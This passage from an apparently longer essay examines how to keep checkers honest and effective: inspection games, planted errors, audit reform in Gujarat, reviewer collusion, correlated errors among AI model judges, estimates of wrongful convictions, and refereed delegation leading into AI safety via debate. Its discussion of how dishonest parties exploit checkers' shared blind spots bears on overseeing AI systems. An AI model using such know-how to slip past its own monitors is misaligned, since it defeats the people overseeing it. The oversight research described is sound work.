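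Finding an error also does not remove it from the literature. ERROR (2025) drew attention to researchers who had warned journals in 2019 about 172 clinical trials. More than five years later, the journals had retracted only 22.

### Checking whole fields

The Institute for Replication, founded by the economist Abel Brodeur, rewards people who check papers with academic credit instead of cash. It holds one-day "replication games", in which small teams rerun the analyses in recent papers. Participants can become co-authors of a joint paper about the results, so they can gain a publication even if they find nothing wrong.

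In a 2024 working paper, Brodeur and colleagues reported what teams of researchers found when they rechecked 110 papers from leading economics and political science journals. The teams could fully reproduce the published results from the original data and code in more than 85 per cent of cases. But they found coding errors in about a quarter of the papers, not counting trivial problems such as missing software. They also ran 5,511 new analyses with different choices, such as which observations to include, and about 70 per cent supported the original result.

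SCORE, a project funded by the American defence research agency DARPA, checked research across a wider range of subjects. When its team had to write its own code, it reproduced exactly the same results less than half the time (The New York Times, 2026). The gap between the two projects could have several causes, including that they covered different papers and that authors' code records many small decisions that a published description leaves out.

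Rerunning an author's code doesn't expose invented data, because the same false numbers give the same answer. A replication with new data can expose it, but costs much more. SCORE researchers hoped AI could learn to predict which papers would replicate, making checks far cheaper. The New York Times reports that the predictions were somewhat better than chance but far from perfect.

Credit can bias replicators too. A team that overturns a famous result may receive more attention than one that confirms it, and if there are enough ways to analyse the data, it can usually find one that makes the result disappear. Teams should therefore publish their plans before seeing any results, and the organiser should report every attempt.

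### A court for scientific facts

In 1967 the American physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed an institution to judge the scientific facts behind public decisions. A presidential advisory group developed the idea in 1976, and it became known as the science court. Scientists on each side would list their factual claims and agree on as many as they could. They would then cross-examine each other about the rest in front of a panel of scientists from neighbouring fields who had no stake in the dispute. The panel would publish its factual findings and leave policy to elected officials.

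Under this design, the judges know enough to follow the argument, and each side can attack and reply. But the government never adopted it. Critics such as Dorothy Nelkin and Barry Casper doubted that anyone could separate the facts from the politics so neatly. Others feared that an official ruling would make a provisional finding look final.

In the late 1970s, farmers in Minnesota were fighting a high-voltage power line, and the governor offered a science court to examine its effects on health. The farmers also wanted to argue about whether anyone needed the line. The parties never agreed on terms, and the court never sat. A finding that the line was safe would not have settled whether it was needed, which was the question that mattered most to the farmers.

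Kantrowitz's court may still suit narrower disputes. Before a hearing, the organiser could ask both sides to write down what they would do if they lost on the facts. If they would do the same as if they had won, the hearing will not resolve the dispute.

### Critics who do not mean it

When nobody sincerely disagrees, an organiser has to appoint a devil's advocate, someone assigned to argue against the favoured view. Charles Schwenk pooled the experiments on this technique in 1990. He found that people made better decisions after hearing a devil's advocate criticise a plan than after hearing only an expert's recommendation. The results were less consistent when the critic also presented a complete rival plan.

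In a 2001 study by Charlan Nemeth and colleagues, groups discussed a problem with someone who argued for a minority view, either sincerely or as an assigned devil's advocate. Sincere dissenters stimulated more and better solutions than devil's advocates did, even when the group knew that the devil's advocate privately agreed with the assigned position, so the role itself seems to have weakened the challenge. In a related experiment, people who heard a devil's advocate thought up more arguments for what they already believed.

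An appointed critic therefore seems better than none, but not as good as one who sincerely disagrees. But these experiments measured the quality of ideas and decisions, not whether a judge found the truth. The devil's advocates also had nothing to gain. Lawyers and ERROR's reviewers take on their roles for pay, but they gain more if they find a real weakness, which may partly make up for their lack of conviction.

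Anyone who assigns sides to lawyers, scientists or AI models should test whether assigned critics find as many planted errors as sincere critics do, and whether judges discount a sound argument when they know the speaker didn't choose which side to argue.

### Matching the design to the dispute

An adversarial collaboration is worth doing only when the two camps can name a result that would count against one camp's view more than the other's. Otherwise, both will probably claim success. A paper that nobody contests needs a paid critic, and funders are well placed to provide one because they can require grant recipients to share data and code. That requirement would also solve ERROR's problem with authors who refuse to cooperate.

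| Situation | Design to try | What to settle first |
|---|---|---|
| Two camps expect different results from an experiment that both accept | Adversarial collaboration | How far each result should change each camp's confidence |
| An influential paper has no obvious opponent | Paid error-hunting | Who decides how serious an error is, and whether the author can refuse |
| Readers doubt the reliability of a whole field | Replication of a random sample of its papers | A published plan for each attempt, and a promise to report every result |
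| Someone may have invented data | Inspection of the original records, or an independent experiment with new data | Access that does not depend on the suspect's goodwill |
| Officials need an answer to a narrow factual question on which experts disagree | A public contest before neutral scientists | Whether both sides accept the question, and whether the answer would change the decision |
| Everyone in the group agrees | A sincere dissenter from outside, or a paid critic if there is none | Whether that critic can find errors planted in a test case |

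## Keeping the checkers honest and at work

A paid critic helps only if she actually reads the paper and has no private arrangement with its author. When checking succeeds, it becomes harder to ensure that she keeps reading, because a critic who never finds anything wrong has less and less reason to look.

### Why some cheating remains

Game theorists study this problem with the inspection game, which grew out of work on arms control, according to *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002). Suppose a funder hires a checker to examine researchers' claims, and she catches every false claim she checks. Checking a claim costs her *c*, and catching a false one earns her *r*. A researcher who makes a false claim gains *g* if the checker misses it and loses *P* if the checker catches it.

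If she checks a share *q* of the claims, a false claim brings its author *g*(1 − *q*) − *Pq* on average. If a share *s* of the claims is false, each check brings her *sr* − *c*. Both amounts are zero when

*q* = *g*/(*g* + *P*) and *s* = *c*/*r*.

If *c* is 1, *r* is 20, *g* is 10 and *P* is 90, then in equilibrium 5 per cent of claims are false and the checker checks 10 per cent of all claims. If false claims fell to 2 per cent, a check would earn her 0.4 on average and cost her 1, so she would stop checking and researchers would start lying again. If false claims rose to 10 per cent, a check would earn her 2 on average, so she would check everything and researchers would lose heavily by lying. The equilibrium rates are the only ones at which neither side can gain by changing its behaviour.

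Each side's behaviour depends on the other side's payoffs, so some obvious remedies fail.

| Change | False claims | Claims that somebody checks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 10% |
| Penalty rises from 90 to 190 | 5% | 5% |
| Reward for a catch rises from 20 to 40 | 2.5% | 10% |
| A second checker joins, and the two split the reward if both catch a claim | 5.1% | 10% |

A harsher penalty for lying lets the checker put in less effort, until lying is as attractive as it was before. Adding a second checker also makes the first put in less effort, because each may have to share the reward.

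Real people calculate less precisely. In a laboratory experiment with 196 people, reported in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009), half could steal from each other and the other half could pay to inspect them. In theory, raising the punishment from 6 points to 25 should have cut inspections from 83 to 20 per cent and left theft at 50 per cent, but both fell. *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut, 2015) reports a later experiment with 200 people, in which higher rewards for inspectors reduced theft, as the game predicts, but also increased inspections, which it does not.

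Penalties are therefore worth having, but they may do less against parties who calculate better than these participants did.

Rewarding honesty can backfire if the checker has to pay the reward. If she owed a bonus of 1 to every honest researcher she checked, checking would cost her more, and false claims would rise to about 9.5 per cent. *Encouraging Compliance* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2014) notes that standard theory predicts more cheating under bonuses and less under fines. Fines did deter cheating in its experiment.

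### Errors that the checker is meant to find

The funder could instead announce a binding rule that the checker must examine a random 11 per cent of claims. Researchers would then lose 1 on average for each false claim, so a sensible researcher who believed the announcement would make none. Avenhaus and colleagues call this kind of commitment "leadership". But the checker would then find no false claims, and the funder could not tell from her reports whether she had looked.

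Zhao, Chen and Zhou (2024) describe the same problem, known as the verifier's dilemma, in blockchains, which are public ledgers that many independent computers keep and check. When few participants cheat, nobody has enough reason to do the checking that deters cheating.

Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017), in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, needed a way to keep checkers working when they designed TrueBit, a market in which strangers carry out computations for pay. They rejected two simple ways to reward checkers. Paying people to check gives them no reason to check properly, and paying them for the errors they find works only if they expect errors to exist. TrueBit therefore pays checkers for finding errors and occasionally forces the people doing the computations to submit wrong answers.

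Rahman (2010) illustrates the idea with a restaurant in *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?*. Ann, the owner, hires Bob to compare the till with the bills every night, a count she has no time to repeat. On some nights she secretly takes money from the till and pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch. On the other nights she pays him only if he reports none.

Suppose Bob's wage is 20, counting takes effort he values at 1, and Ann takes money on 5 per cent of nights. If he never counts and always reports that the till is right, he earns 19 on average. If he counts, he earns 20 minus 1 for the effort, which is also 19. Counting is the better choice once Ann takes money on more than 5 per cent of nights, so the threshold is again *c*/*r*.

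By the same arithmetic, if the funder plants errors in 6 per cent of the claims and pays the checker 20 for each one she finds, every check earns her at least 0.2 on average after her costs, even if all the researchers are honest. She therefore checks every claim and catches every liar. The planted errors cost the funder 1,200 for every 1,000 claims. It could plant them in only 1 per cent of claims if it paid slightly more than 100 for each one found. If the checker spots only a third of errors, as reviewers did in one peer review study, the funder would need to plant three times as many.

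Similar schemes are common. Rahman mentions American airport security, which superimposes images of bombs on inspectors' screens, and shops that hire mystery shoppers to test their staff.

The checker must not be able to tell which errors are planted, or she will look only for those. Teutsch and Reitwießner call the attraction of the prizes for finding planted errors TrueBit's "Achilles' heel", because people will try to win them without doing the checks. Rahman's scheme also fails if the person who makes the deliberate mistake tips off the monitor.

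Ann's deal has another gap. Taken literally, it leaves Bob unpaid on a night when he reports a real theft, because Ann did not take the money. A designer should also pay checkers for reporting genuine errors, and somebody must confirm that those errors are genuine. The designer must also remove every planted error before anyone relies on it.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

A checker may also lose money by catching someone. In 1996 the High Court in the Indian state of Gujarat began requiring yearly audits of industrial plants with a high potential to pollute. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who measured its pollution on three visits a year and reported to the plant and the regulator. An auditor who reported high pollution risked losing the client.

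Auditors had to requalify every two years and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could bar anyone who filed false reports. But plants said they paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement on 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose about half the plants at random and made four changes over two years:

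- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

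Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at plants that still chose their own auditors.

| | Old arrangement | New arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that falsely showed a plant within the legal limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles that fell just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat readings of airborne particles that fell in the same range | 19% | 14% |

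The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. A cluster of readings just under the limit is a useful warning sign, although plants that aimed to meet the limit exactly could also produce one. Here the repeat readings ruled out that explanation.

Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because the dirtiest plants cleaned up. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed, probably because accurate reports changed behaviour mainly where punishment was likely. The regulator used its most severe measures against fewer than one in ten plants that were slightly over a limit, but against more than 70 per cent of those that exceeded it tenfold.

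This is strong evidence that the structure of a procedure can matter more than the character of the people in it. Plants were randomly assigned to the new arrangement, and some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new one, so the difference did not come from replacing worse auditors with better ones. A stricter test, which compares these firms' reports with the repeat readings, found a difference in the same direction, but it used far fewer readings, and the difference could be due to chance.

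The experiment cannot separate the effects of the changes because they were introduced together. Reported pollution jumped under the new arrangement when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that this pay mattered, but something else could have changed at the same time. Duflo and colleagues estimate that taking the measurements cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees per plant, more than the 17,500-rupee difference between the highest and lowest rates of pay. An auditor who considered only the bonus would still have skipped the measurements, so fear of losing future work probably helped.

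Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on each other. If plants could still choose their auditors, for example, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even if their measurements were repeated. A designer who can make only one of the four changes therefore cannot expect a quarter of the benefit. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that the colleges might eventually have started colluding with the auditors.

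### Deals between checkers and the people they check

Higher rewards alone cannot prevent collusion. In the funder's case, an honest report of a false claim earns the checker 20 and leaves the researcher 100 worse off, since he loses 90 and misses out on a gain of 10. Both do better if he secretly pays the checker between 20 and 100 not to report it. A harsher penalty only increases the bribe he is willing to pay.

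If the funder raised the reward above 100, no bribe would be large enough. But the two could then agree that he would make a false claim for her to catch. He would lose 90, she would earn more than 100, and they would share the difference.

In science, the reward is more likely to be a favour than money. In July 2025 the publisher Frontiers said that a network of authors and editors had reviewed papers without declaring their conflicts of interest and had manipulated citations. It was retracting 122 articles in five journals and said that more than 4,000 articles at seven other publishers deserved scrutiny, according to Research Information's *Frontiers “uncovers peer review manipulation network”*. Members of such a network can reward a kind review with a citation or a kind review in return.

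Retraction Watch's *Frontiers to retract 122 articles* (2025) reports that the investigation could not establish whether everyone involved in the papers knew about the misconduct. An Elsevier journal has since retracted 120 papers over coordinated manipulation of peer review in guest-edited special issues, according to Retraction Watch's *Biology journal pulls 100+ articles and counting from special issues*.

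Choosing reviewers at random makes it harder for them to collude. Suppose 10 of a journal's 200 reviewers have agreed to praise each other's papers. If an editor picks two reviewers at random for a paper by one of the ten, at least one will belong to the group about 9 per cent of the time, and both will about 0.2 per cent of the time. An editor who belongs to the group and picks the reviewers deliberately can choose two other members every time. Few of the 200 may understand the paper, but an editor can choose at random among those who do.

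Frontiers prints reviewers' names beside each accepted article, which allowed a reader to spot the possible conflict of interest that prompted its investigation. But printing the names also tells authors which reviewers to reward for approving their work. A reasonable compromise is to keep the names secret until the decision and then publish them. Editors can also search past reviews for pairs of people who repeatedly approve each other's work.

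### Two checkers with the same blind spot

Honest checkers can make the same mistake without colluding, as jurors sometimes do. Suppose two checkers each miss 30 per cent of false claims. The chance that both miss a given false claim is 0.3² + *ρ* × 0.3 × 0.7, where *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if they are identical.

| Correlation | False claims that both miss |
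|---|---|
| 0 | 9% |
| 0.21 | 13% |
| 0.56 | 21% |
| 1 | 30% |

The two middle correlations come from AI models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models judge which of two answers was better, using pairs that already had trusted labels. Ten judges based on five small models had an average error correlation of 0.21. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

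The researchers calculate that a panel of *n* judges is worth *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent judges. The ten small judges are worth about 3.5 and the three leading ones about 1.4. These figures measure the information in the votes, so they do not mean that three or four judges could replace the ten.

Using models from different companies may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models shared more errors when they came from the same developer, and also when they were individually more accurate. In one of Hossain and colleagues' tests, leading models from different companies shared about as many errors as three Google models did. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two kinds of AI judge, and could not determine the cause.

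Adding a weaker checker that makes different mistakes can help more than adding a second strong one. If one checker misses 30 per cent of false claims and a second misses half but errs independently, the pair misses 15 per cent. Two checkers that each miss 30 per cent, with a correlation of 0.56 between their misses, together miss 21 per cent. Hossain and colleagues found almost no correlation between the errors of leading models and those of small ones. Adding five small judges to six leading ones made the panel equivalent to about 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9.

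However, the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5 per cent of the time, while the three leading models from different companies reached 93.3 per cent without help. In a majority vote, weak judges can outvote strong ones. Including them is safer when one objection is enough to prompt a closer look, though someone must then investigate their false alarms.

This arithmetic also assumes that false claims are distributed at random. A dishonest researcher who knows what kinds of false claim both checkers overlook will make those kinds, and the pair will catch none of them, however well they do on average. Planted errors will reveal this shared blind spot only if the person who plants them doesn't have it too.

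## Measuring how often the procedure is wrong

A court that convicts someone of burglary, or a journal that accepts a paper, seldom learns whether it was right. People often report how confident the judges felt, how satisfied the parties were or whether the public thinks the procedure is fair, because these are much easier to find out, but none of them measures how often the procedure is wrong. Someone who plants errors knows the right answer and can count how often the checkers find them.

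### Fairness and accuracy

*Procedure and Outcome Effects on Reactions to Adjudicated Resolution of Conflicts* reports an experiment in which researchers led 111 male students to believe they had been accused of wrongdoing. Every student knew he was innocent. After an adversary or a nonadversary trial, the researchers told each student that the verdict was innocent or guilty. The students thought the adversary procedure was fairer and rated its verdicts as more accurate and less biased, although they could tell that a guilty verdict was equally wrong under both procedures.

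Sevier (2020), in *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure*, asked 198 American adults to read about a woman who sued a drug company after an antibiotic apparently made her ill. Some read an adversarial version, in which the parties called and cross-examined the witnesses, and the rest read an inquisitorial version with the same evidence, in which the judge did nearly all the questioning. On a seven-point scale, readers gave the inquisitorial version 5.13 for finding the truth and the adversarial version 4.62. For justice, they gave the inquisitorial version 3.67 and the adversarial version 5.08. They rated the two procedures equally legitimate, and these ratings were more closely related to their ratings for justice than to those for truth.

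The accused students thought the adversary verdict more accurate, while Sevier's readers expected more truth from the inquisitorial procedure. Neither opinion shows which procedure is wrong less often. *The Truth-Justice Tradeoff* (Sevier, 2014) found that litigants' views of the adversarial system depended heavily on the outcome, while their views of the inquisitorial system did not. What people say in a survey as they leave an adversarial court therefore partly depends on who won.

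Courts need people to accept their decisions, so perceived fairness is worth measuring for its own sake, but not as a substitute for accuracy.

### Two opinions on the same case

When two judges reach different verdicts on the same case, at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement sets a minimum error rate, as it did for the two NeurIPS committees. If two judges agree on 80 per cent of cases, they are wrong at least 10 per cent of the time on average. The true rate could be much higher, because both may be wrong when they agree.

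In the 1950s, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked the judges in more than 3,500 American jury trials how they would have decided the case. *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, 2005) repeated part of the study with more than 300 trials held in 2000 and 2001 in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, DC. The table leaves out juries that could not reach a verdict.

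| | 1950s | 2000–01 |
|---|---|---|
| Both would convict | 65.6% | 64.1% |
| Both would acquit | 14.2% | 12.8% |
| Only the judge would convict | 17.9% | 17.6% |
| Only the jury would convict | 2.3% | 5.5% |

Judges and juries agreed in almost 80 per cent of cases in the first study and 77 per cent in the second. But they would have agreed in 62 per cent of cases even if they had ignored the evidence and convicted at the same rates.

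Spencer (2006), in *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts*, used these figures to estimate how often juries are right. If judge and jury are each right with probability *p* and their errors are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

*p*² + (1 − *p*)².

Setting this equal to the observed agreement gives an accuracy of 87 per cent for the later trials and 89 per cent for the earlier ones. An accuracy of 13 per cent would fit the later trials equally well, and is ruled out only by assuming that courts do better than a coin toss.

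Spencer thinks 87 per cent is probably too high. A convincing liar may fool both judge and jury, and their agreement then raises the estimate even though both are wrong. If shared errors and similar effects added 6.5 percentage points to the agreement rate, juries would be right only 82 per cent of the time. The estimate also falls to 82 per cent if judges are ten points more accurate than juries, and rises to 92 per cent if judges are ten points less accurate.

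The legal blog Defending People (2007) criticised the assumption of equal accuracy and suggested that judges might pretend to agree or disagree with the jury's verdict. The later study guarded against this by asking judges for their own verdict before the jury returned. But the judges' verdicts had no legal effect, and Eisenberg and colleagues accept that some judges might have decided differently if they had.

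Judges and juries can also disagree without either having misread the facts. Farrell and Givelber (2010), in *Liberation Reconsidered*, note that the jury is usually more lenient. According to the encyclopedia entry *Jury*, Kalven and Zeisel attributed 34 per cent of the disagreements to the facts alone, 21 per cent to values alone (such as a broader idea of self-defence than the law allows), and 45 per cent to both. Eisenberg and colleagues conclude that judges are willing to convict on less evidence than juries. For example, if both think guilt is 85 per cent likely, a judge who requires 80 per cent will convict, while a jury that requires 90 per cent will acquit.

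Anyone measuring errors must therefore decide whether a correct conviction means that the accused committed the crime or that the evidence was strong enough to convict. Spencer's formula works with either definition, but the resulting error rates measure different things.

### Two kinds of mistake

Spencer also estimated wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals separately using a statistical model based on judges' and jurors' ratings of the evidence's strength. The table applies one version of the model to 1,000 defendants, about 280 of whom are innocent by the model's estimate. The last row uses the ten-to-one weighting from Blackstone's maxim.

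| | Juries | Judges |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent defendants convicted | 70 | 104 |
| Guilty defendants acquitted | 101 | 14 |
| Total errors | 171 | 118 |
| Harm, if a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad | 801 | 1,054 |

The judges make fewer mistakes than the juries but do more harm, because more of their mistakes are wrongful convictions. A designer would choose the judges based on overall accuracy alone, but the juries based on Blackstone's ratio.

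The phrase "rate of wrongful conviction" can refer to any of three figures. In this example, juries convict 25 per cent of innocent defendants, about 10 per cent of the people they convict are innocent, and 7 per cent of all trials end in a wrongful conviction.

The estimates are uncertain, partly because they come from 290 trials in four places that do not represent the country. The judges' lower rate of wrongful acquittals is probably not due to chance, but their higher rate of wrongful convictions and their small lead in overall accuracy could be. In another version of the model, the estimate is that juries convict 20 per cent of innocent defendants. The model may also misclassify some guilty people as innocent because the evidence against them was weak.

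The method is still useful to a designer because it needs only a second opinion on each case. An expert observer can supply one when there is no jury (Spencer, 2007, *On Measuring the Balance between Wrongful Convictions and Wrongful Acquittals*).

### What exonerations reveal

In 2006 the US Supreme Court justice Antonin Scalia put the error rate of criminal convictions at 0.027 per cent. *Rate of false conviction of criminal defendants who are sentenced to death* (Gross, O'Brien and colleagues, 2014) calls this claim silly. Scalia got the figure by dividing the number of known exonerations, nearly all for murder or rape, by the number of all felony convictions, including those for burglary and drug offences, which almost nobody re-examines.

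Death sentences are more informative because lawyers and courts keep re-examining them. They make up less than 0.1 per cent of American prison sentences but accounted for about 12 per cent of known exonerations between 1989 and early 2012.

Between 1973 and 2004, American courts sentenced 7,482 people to death. Of these, 117, or 1.6 per cent, were exonerated in proceedings that began before the end of 2004. This count understates the number of wrongful convictions, partly because many of the others had been sentenced only recently, and exoneration takes about ten years on average. More than a third had also left death row for an ordinary prison, after which people mostly stop looking for errors. Gross and colleagues found that prisoners who no longer faced execution were exonerated at about one eighth the rate of those who did.

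To correct for this, they used survival analysis, which medical researchers use when patients leave a study early. For example, say there are 100 prisoners on death row. In the first year, the courts exonerate one and move 50 to ordinary prisons. In the second year, they exonerate one of the remaining 49. A simple count gives an exoneration rate of 2 per cent. But a prisoner who stayed on death row for both years had a 99/100 chance of not being exonerated in the first year and a 48/49 chance in the second. The product is about 97 per cent, so the estimated exoneration rate is about 3 per cent.

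On the real data, the method gives 4.1 per cent after 21.4 years on death row, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2.8 to 5.2 per cent.

The calculation assumes that prisoners who left death row were as likely to be innocent as those who stayed, which Gross and colleagues doubt. Courts try hardest to avoid executing innocent people, so executed prisoners are probably less likely to be innocent, and prisoners whose sentences were reduced are probably more likely. If none of the executed prisoners would have been exonerated, and those with reduced sentences were twice as likely as average to be exonerated, the estimate would be 4.4 per cent.

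They also call their figure conservative because it counts an innocent prisoner as guilty if nobody proves his innocence within two decades. Some exonerated prisoners may have been guilty, but even if one in ten were, the estimate would fall only to 3.7 per cent.

The figure may not hold for other crimes. Pressure to solve a murder may lead prosecutors to pursue weak cases, which would make errors more common in murder cases. On the other hand, most American felony convictions follow plea bargains, and few of those receive any later review. Nobody knows which difference matters more. Exonerations also provide no evidence of how often juries acquit guilty people.

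*Where Have All the Innocents Gone?* reports other estimates ranging from 0.027 to 15 per cent, with most between 0.5 and 2 per cent. Its own estimate, based on claims to a North Carolina commission that investigates possible wrongful convictions, is 0.125 to 0.5 per cent. That method depends on innocent prisoners applying and on the commission recognising them. *Comparative perspectives on wrongful convictions*, a review by Toglia, Helm and colleagues (2026), gives about 1 to 5 per cent for capital cases and about 11 per cent in some contexts.

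### Comparing countries

Much less is known about inquisitorial courts. In *European exonerations*, Schneider, Geven and Schell-Leugers (2026) found 144 exonerations in 20 European countries, most of which have inquisitorial traditions, but they say the true rate of wrongful conviction is unknown. Toglia and colleagues compare the Netherlands' inquisitorial system with two adversarial systems.

| | United States | England and Wales | Netherlands |
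|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded exonerations | 3,797 | 420 | 15 |
| Cases covered | Exonerations since 1989 | Convictions since 1970 | Convictions since 1970 |
| Guilty pleas | More than 90% of cases | 70–80% of defendants | No established system |
| Appeal after a serious trial | Mainly checks whether the court followed the rules | Asks whether the conviction is "safe" | New judges review the whole case |

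This is roughly eleven exonerations per million people in the United States and fewer than one per million in the Netherlands. The European registry leaves out convictions overturned on ordinary appeal, so it misses any mistakes that Dutch appeal judges correct. It also relies on public sources, because researchers in most European countries cannot see the court files. The difference in rates therefore doesn't show that Dutch courts are more than ten times as accurate.

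Counts also depend on how hard a country looks for mistakes, so a country that rarely reopens cases can look more accurate than one that corrects its mistakes. In the British data, courts overturned 260 convictions after referrals by the Criminal Cases Review Commission, an independent body that investigates possible miscarriages of justice. A review body contributed to only 12 of the 144 European exonerations. One scandal, over the prosecution of people who ran local post offices, accounts for 97 of the 420 cases in England and Wales.

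Dutch appeals could provide a better comparison. Three new judges review the whole case, so their disagreements with the first court would give a minimum error rate, much as disagreements between judges and juries do. The rate would apply only to appealed verdicts, and researchers would have to exclude reversals caused by new evidence.

### What a replication rate measures

Scientists can check a finding by repeating the study with new data. The replication rate is the share of findings that pass this check, but it is not the share that are true.

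A repeat study can miss a real effect because it has too few participants, or confirm a false one by chance. Suppose 60 per cent of a journal's findings are true, and repeat studies confirm 80 per cent of the true findings and 5 per cent of the false ones. The replication rate is then 50 per cent. If the repeat studies were smaller and confirmed only 60 per cent of the true findings, the same replication rate would mean that about 82 per cent of the findings were true.

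A finding can also replicate and still mislead. If a questionnaire measures politeness when its designers think it measures honesty, every careful repeat will produce the same wrong conclusion. A failed replication, in turn, may not mean the original finding was wrong if the second study used different people or a different method.

Replication rates for published papers are weak evidence of how well peer review works, because they leave out the papers that journals rejected. If 60 per cent of both accepted and rejected findings replicated, the reviewers would have added nothing to reliability. To measure their contribution, researchers would have to repeat a random sample of accepted studies and a random sample of rejected ones.

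### A test plan

The most direct test uses cases whose answers the organiser knows and the judge cannot look up. A court might film a staged crime, as Damaška proposed, or remove the DNA result from the file of an old case that DNA later settled. A journal can add errors to sound papers. When nobody knows the answer, statistics can sometimes help estimate it. *Estimating Juror Accuracy, Juror Ability, and the Relationship Between Them* (2011) inferred the correct verdicts in five invented cases from the responses of 1,318 adults, and the inferred verdicts matched the judge's instructions on the law. This method tests how well people apply a rule, but is less suited to finding a fact that almost everyone gets wrong.

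The test needs enough cases to measure the error rate precisely. If a procedure accepts 10 of 100 false claims, its true rate of false acceptance could be from about 5 to 18 per cent. If it accepts 40 of 400, the range narrows to about 7 to 13 per cent. Even a procedure that accepts none of 100 false claims might accept 3 per cent in the long run.

The organiser should report false acceptances as a share of all false claims, and false rejections as a share of all true ones. If a journal accepts 10 per cent of false claims and rejects 20 per cent of true ones, 11 per cent of what it publishes is false when half of the submissions are false. If many more poor papers arrive and the false share of submissions rises to 90 per cent, 53 per cent of what it publishes will be false, even though its reviewers are as good as before.

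A comparison group of equally able judges should decide the same cases from the basic file, with no advocates and the same amount of time. If judges are right 80 per cent of the time after hearing a contest and 82 per cent without one, the contest is making their decisions less accurate.

Both error rates matter here too. Judges working alone might accept 20 per cent of false claims and reject 20 per cent of true ones. If a contest changed these figures to 30 and 5 per cent, accuracy on an equal mix of true and false claims would rise from 80 to 82.5 per cent, but the judges would accept 50 per cent more false claims. The organiser should decide before the test whether that is acceptable.

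One round of testing is not enough, because advocates need time to learn what persuades the judge. The organiser should offer them real rewards for winning, even when they are assigned the false side, and use new cases in every round so that nobody can rely on memory. If false acceptances rise from 10 per cent in the first round to 14 in the second and 19 in the third, the average of about 14 per cent understates the current rate. The organiser should keep testing until the rate stops rising, and start again whenever the rules, the rewards or the participants change.

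## Designing a contest between machines for a weaker judge

Test cases are useful only if somebody already knows the answers. For the hardest work people give to AI models, nobody does, and the judge may understand less than either contestant. Such a judge can still reach the right answer under some conditions. These conditions are easiest to see in calculations, where every step has one correct result.

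### Two computers and a referee

Suppose a client needs the result of a calculation with 1,048,576 steps but can carry out only one step herself. She pays for two other computers to do the whole calculation, and they return different results. *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) shows how she can find out which one is right, using a method called refereed delegation.

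Each computer records its complete state, meaning the contents of its memory and its place in the program, after every step. The two start in the same state and end in different ones. The client asks both for their state at the halfway point, then looks for the disagreement in the first half if the states differ and in the second half if they match.

Suppose one computer cheats at step 700,000. The two computers report the same state at step 524,288, different states at 786,432, the same state at 655,360 and different states at 720,896. Each question halves the disputed range, so after 20 questions only one step remains. The computers report the same state before that step and different states after it. The client carries out the step herself and rejects the computer that got it wrong.

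The dishonest computer can also lie about the intermediate states, but that only changes which step exposes it. As long as one computer is honest, any state they both agree on is correct. The honest computer has done the whole calculation, so it can answer from its own record and doesn't need to be good at spotting errors.

The method fails if neither computer is honest. When both return the same wrong result, the client accepts it without asking anything. When they return different wrong results, she may accept the result from the computer that did the disputed step correctly.

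The client must also stop the computers from changing their records during the questioning. *Specular* (2022) explains the usual solution, in which each computer sends a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from its state. Nobody can feasibly find two states with the same hash, so sending one commits the computer to a single state. At the end, the client asks for the state before the disputed step and checks it against the hash that both computers sent. The disputed step must also be simple enough for her to carry out and have only one correct result.

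The method works in practice. *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013) describes a version for Windows programs that ran on real cloud servers. Some blockchains use the same idea, under the name fraud proofs. An operator does the calculations off the blockchain and posts the result. Anyone who disagrees can challenge it, and the blockchain then acts as the referee by checking one step. According to *Refereed Learning* (2025), one of Canetti and colleagues' protocols is in commercial use among self-interested competitors.

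Teutsch and Reitwießner thought they couldn't assume that a network of self-interested strangers would include an honest one, so TrueBit pays people to look for errors. They also shortened the questioning by comparing several intermediate states at once. If each round divides the disputed stretch into 32 parts instead of two, four rounds are enough to narrow a million steps to one.

### From calculations to arguments

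Most arguments don't come with a list of steps that everyone must follow. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a contest for these arguments too, as a way to train models on questions that people cannot judge directly. Two models, usually called Alice and Bob, answer the same question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which model gave the most true, useful information. The judge's decisions serve as training rewards, where one model gains what the other loses, so a trained model can later answer questions without a debate.

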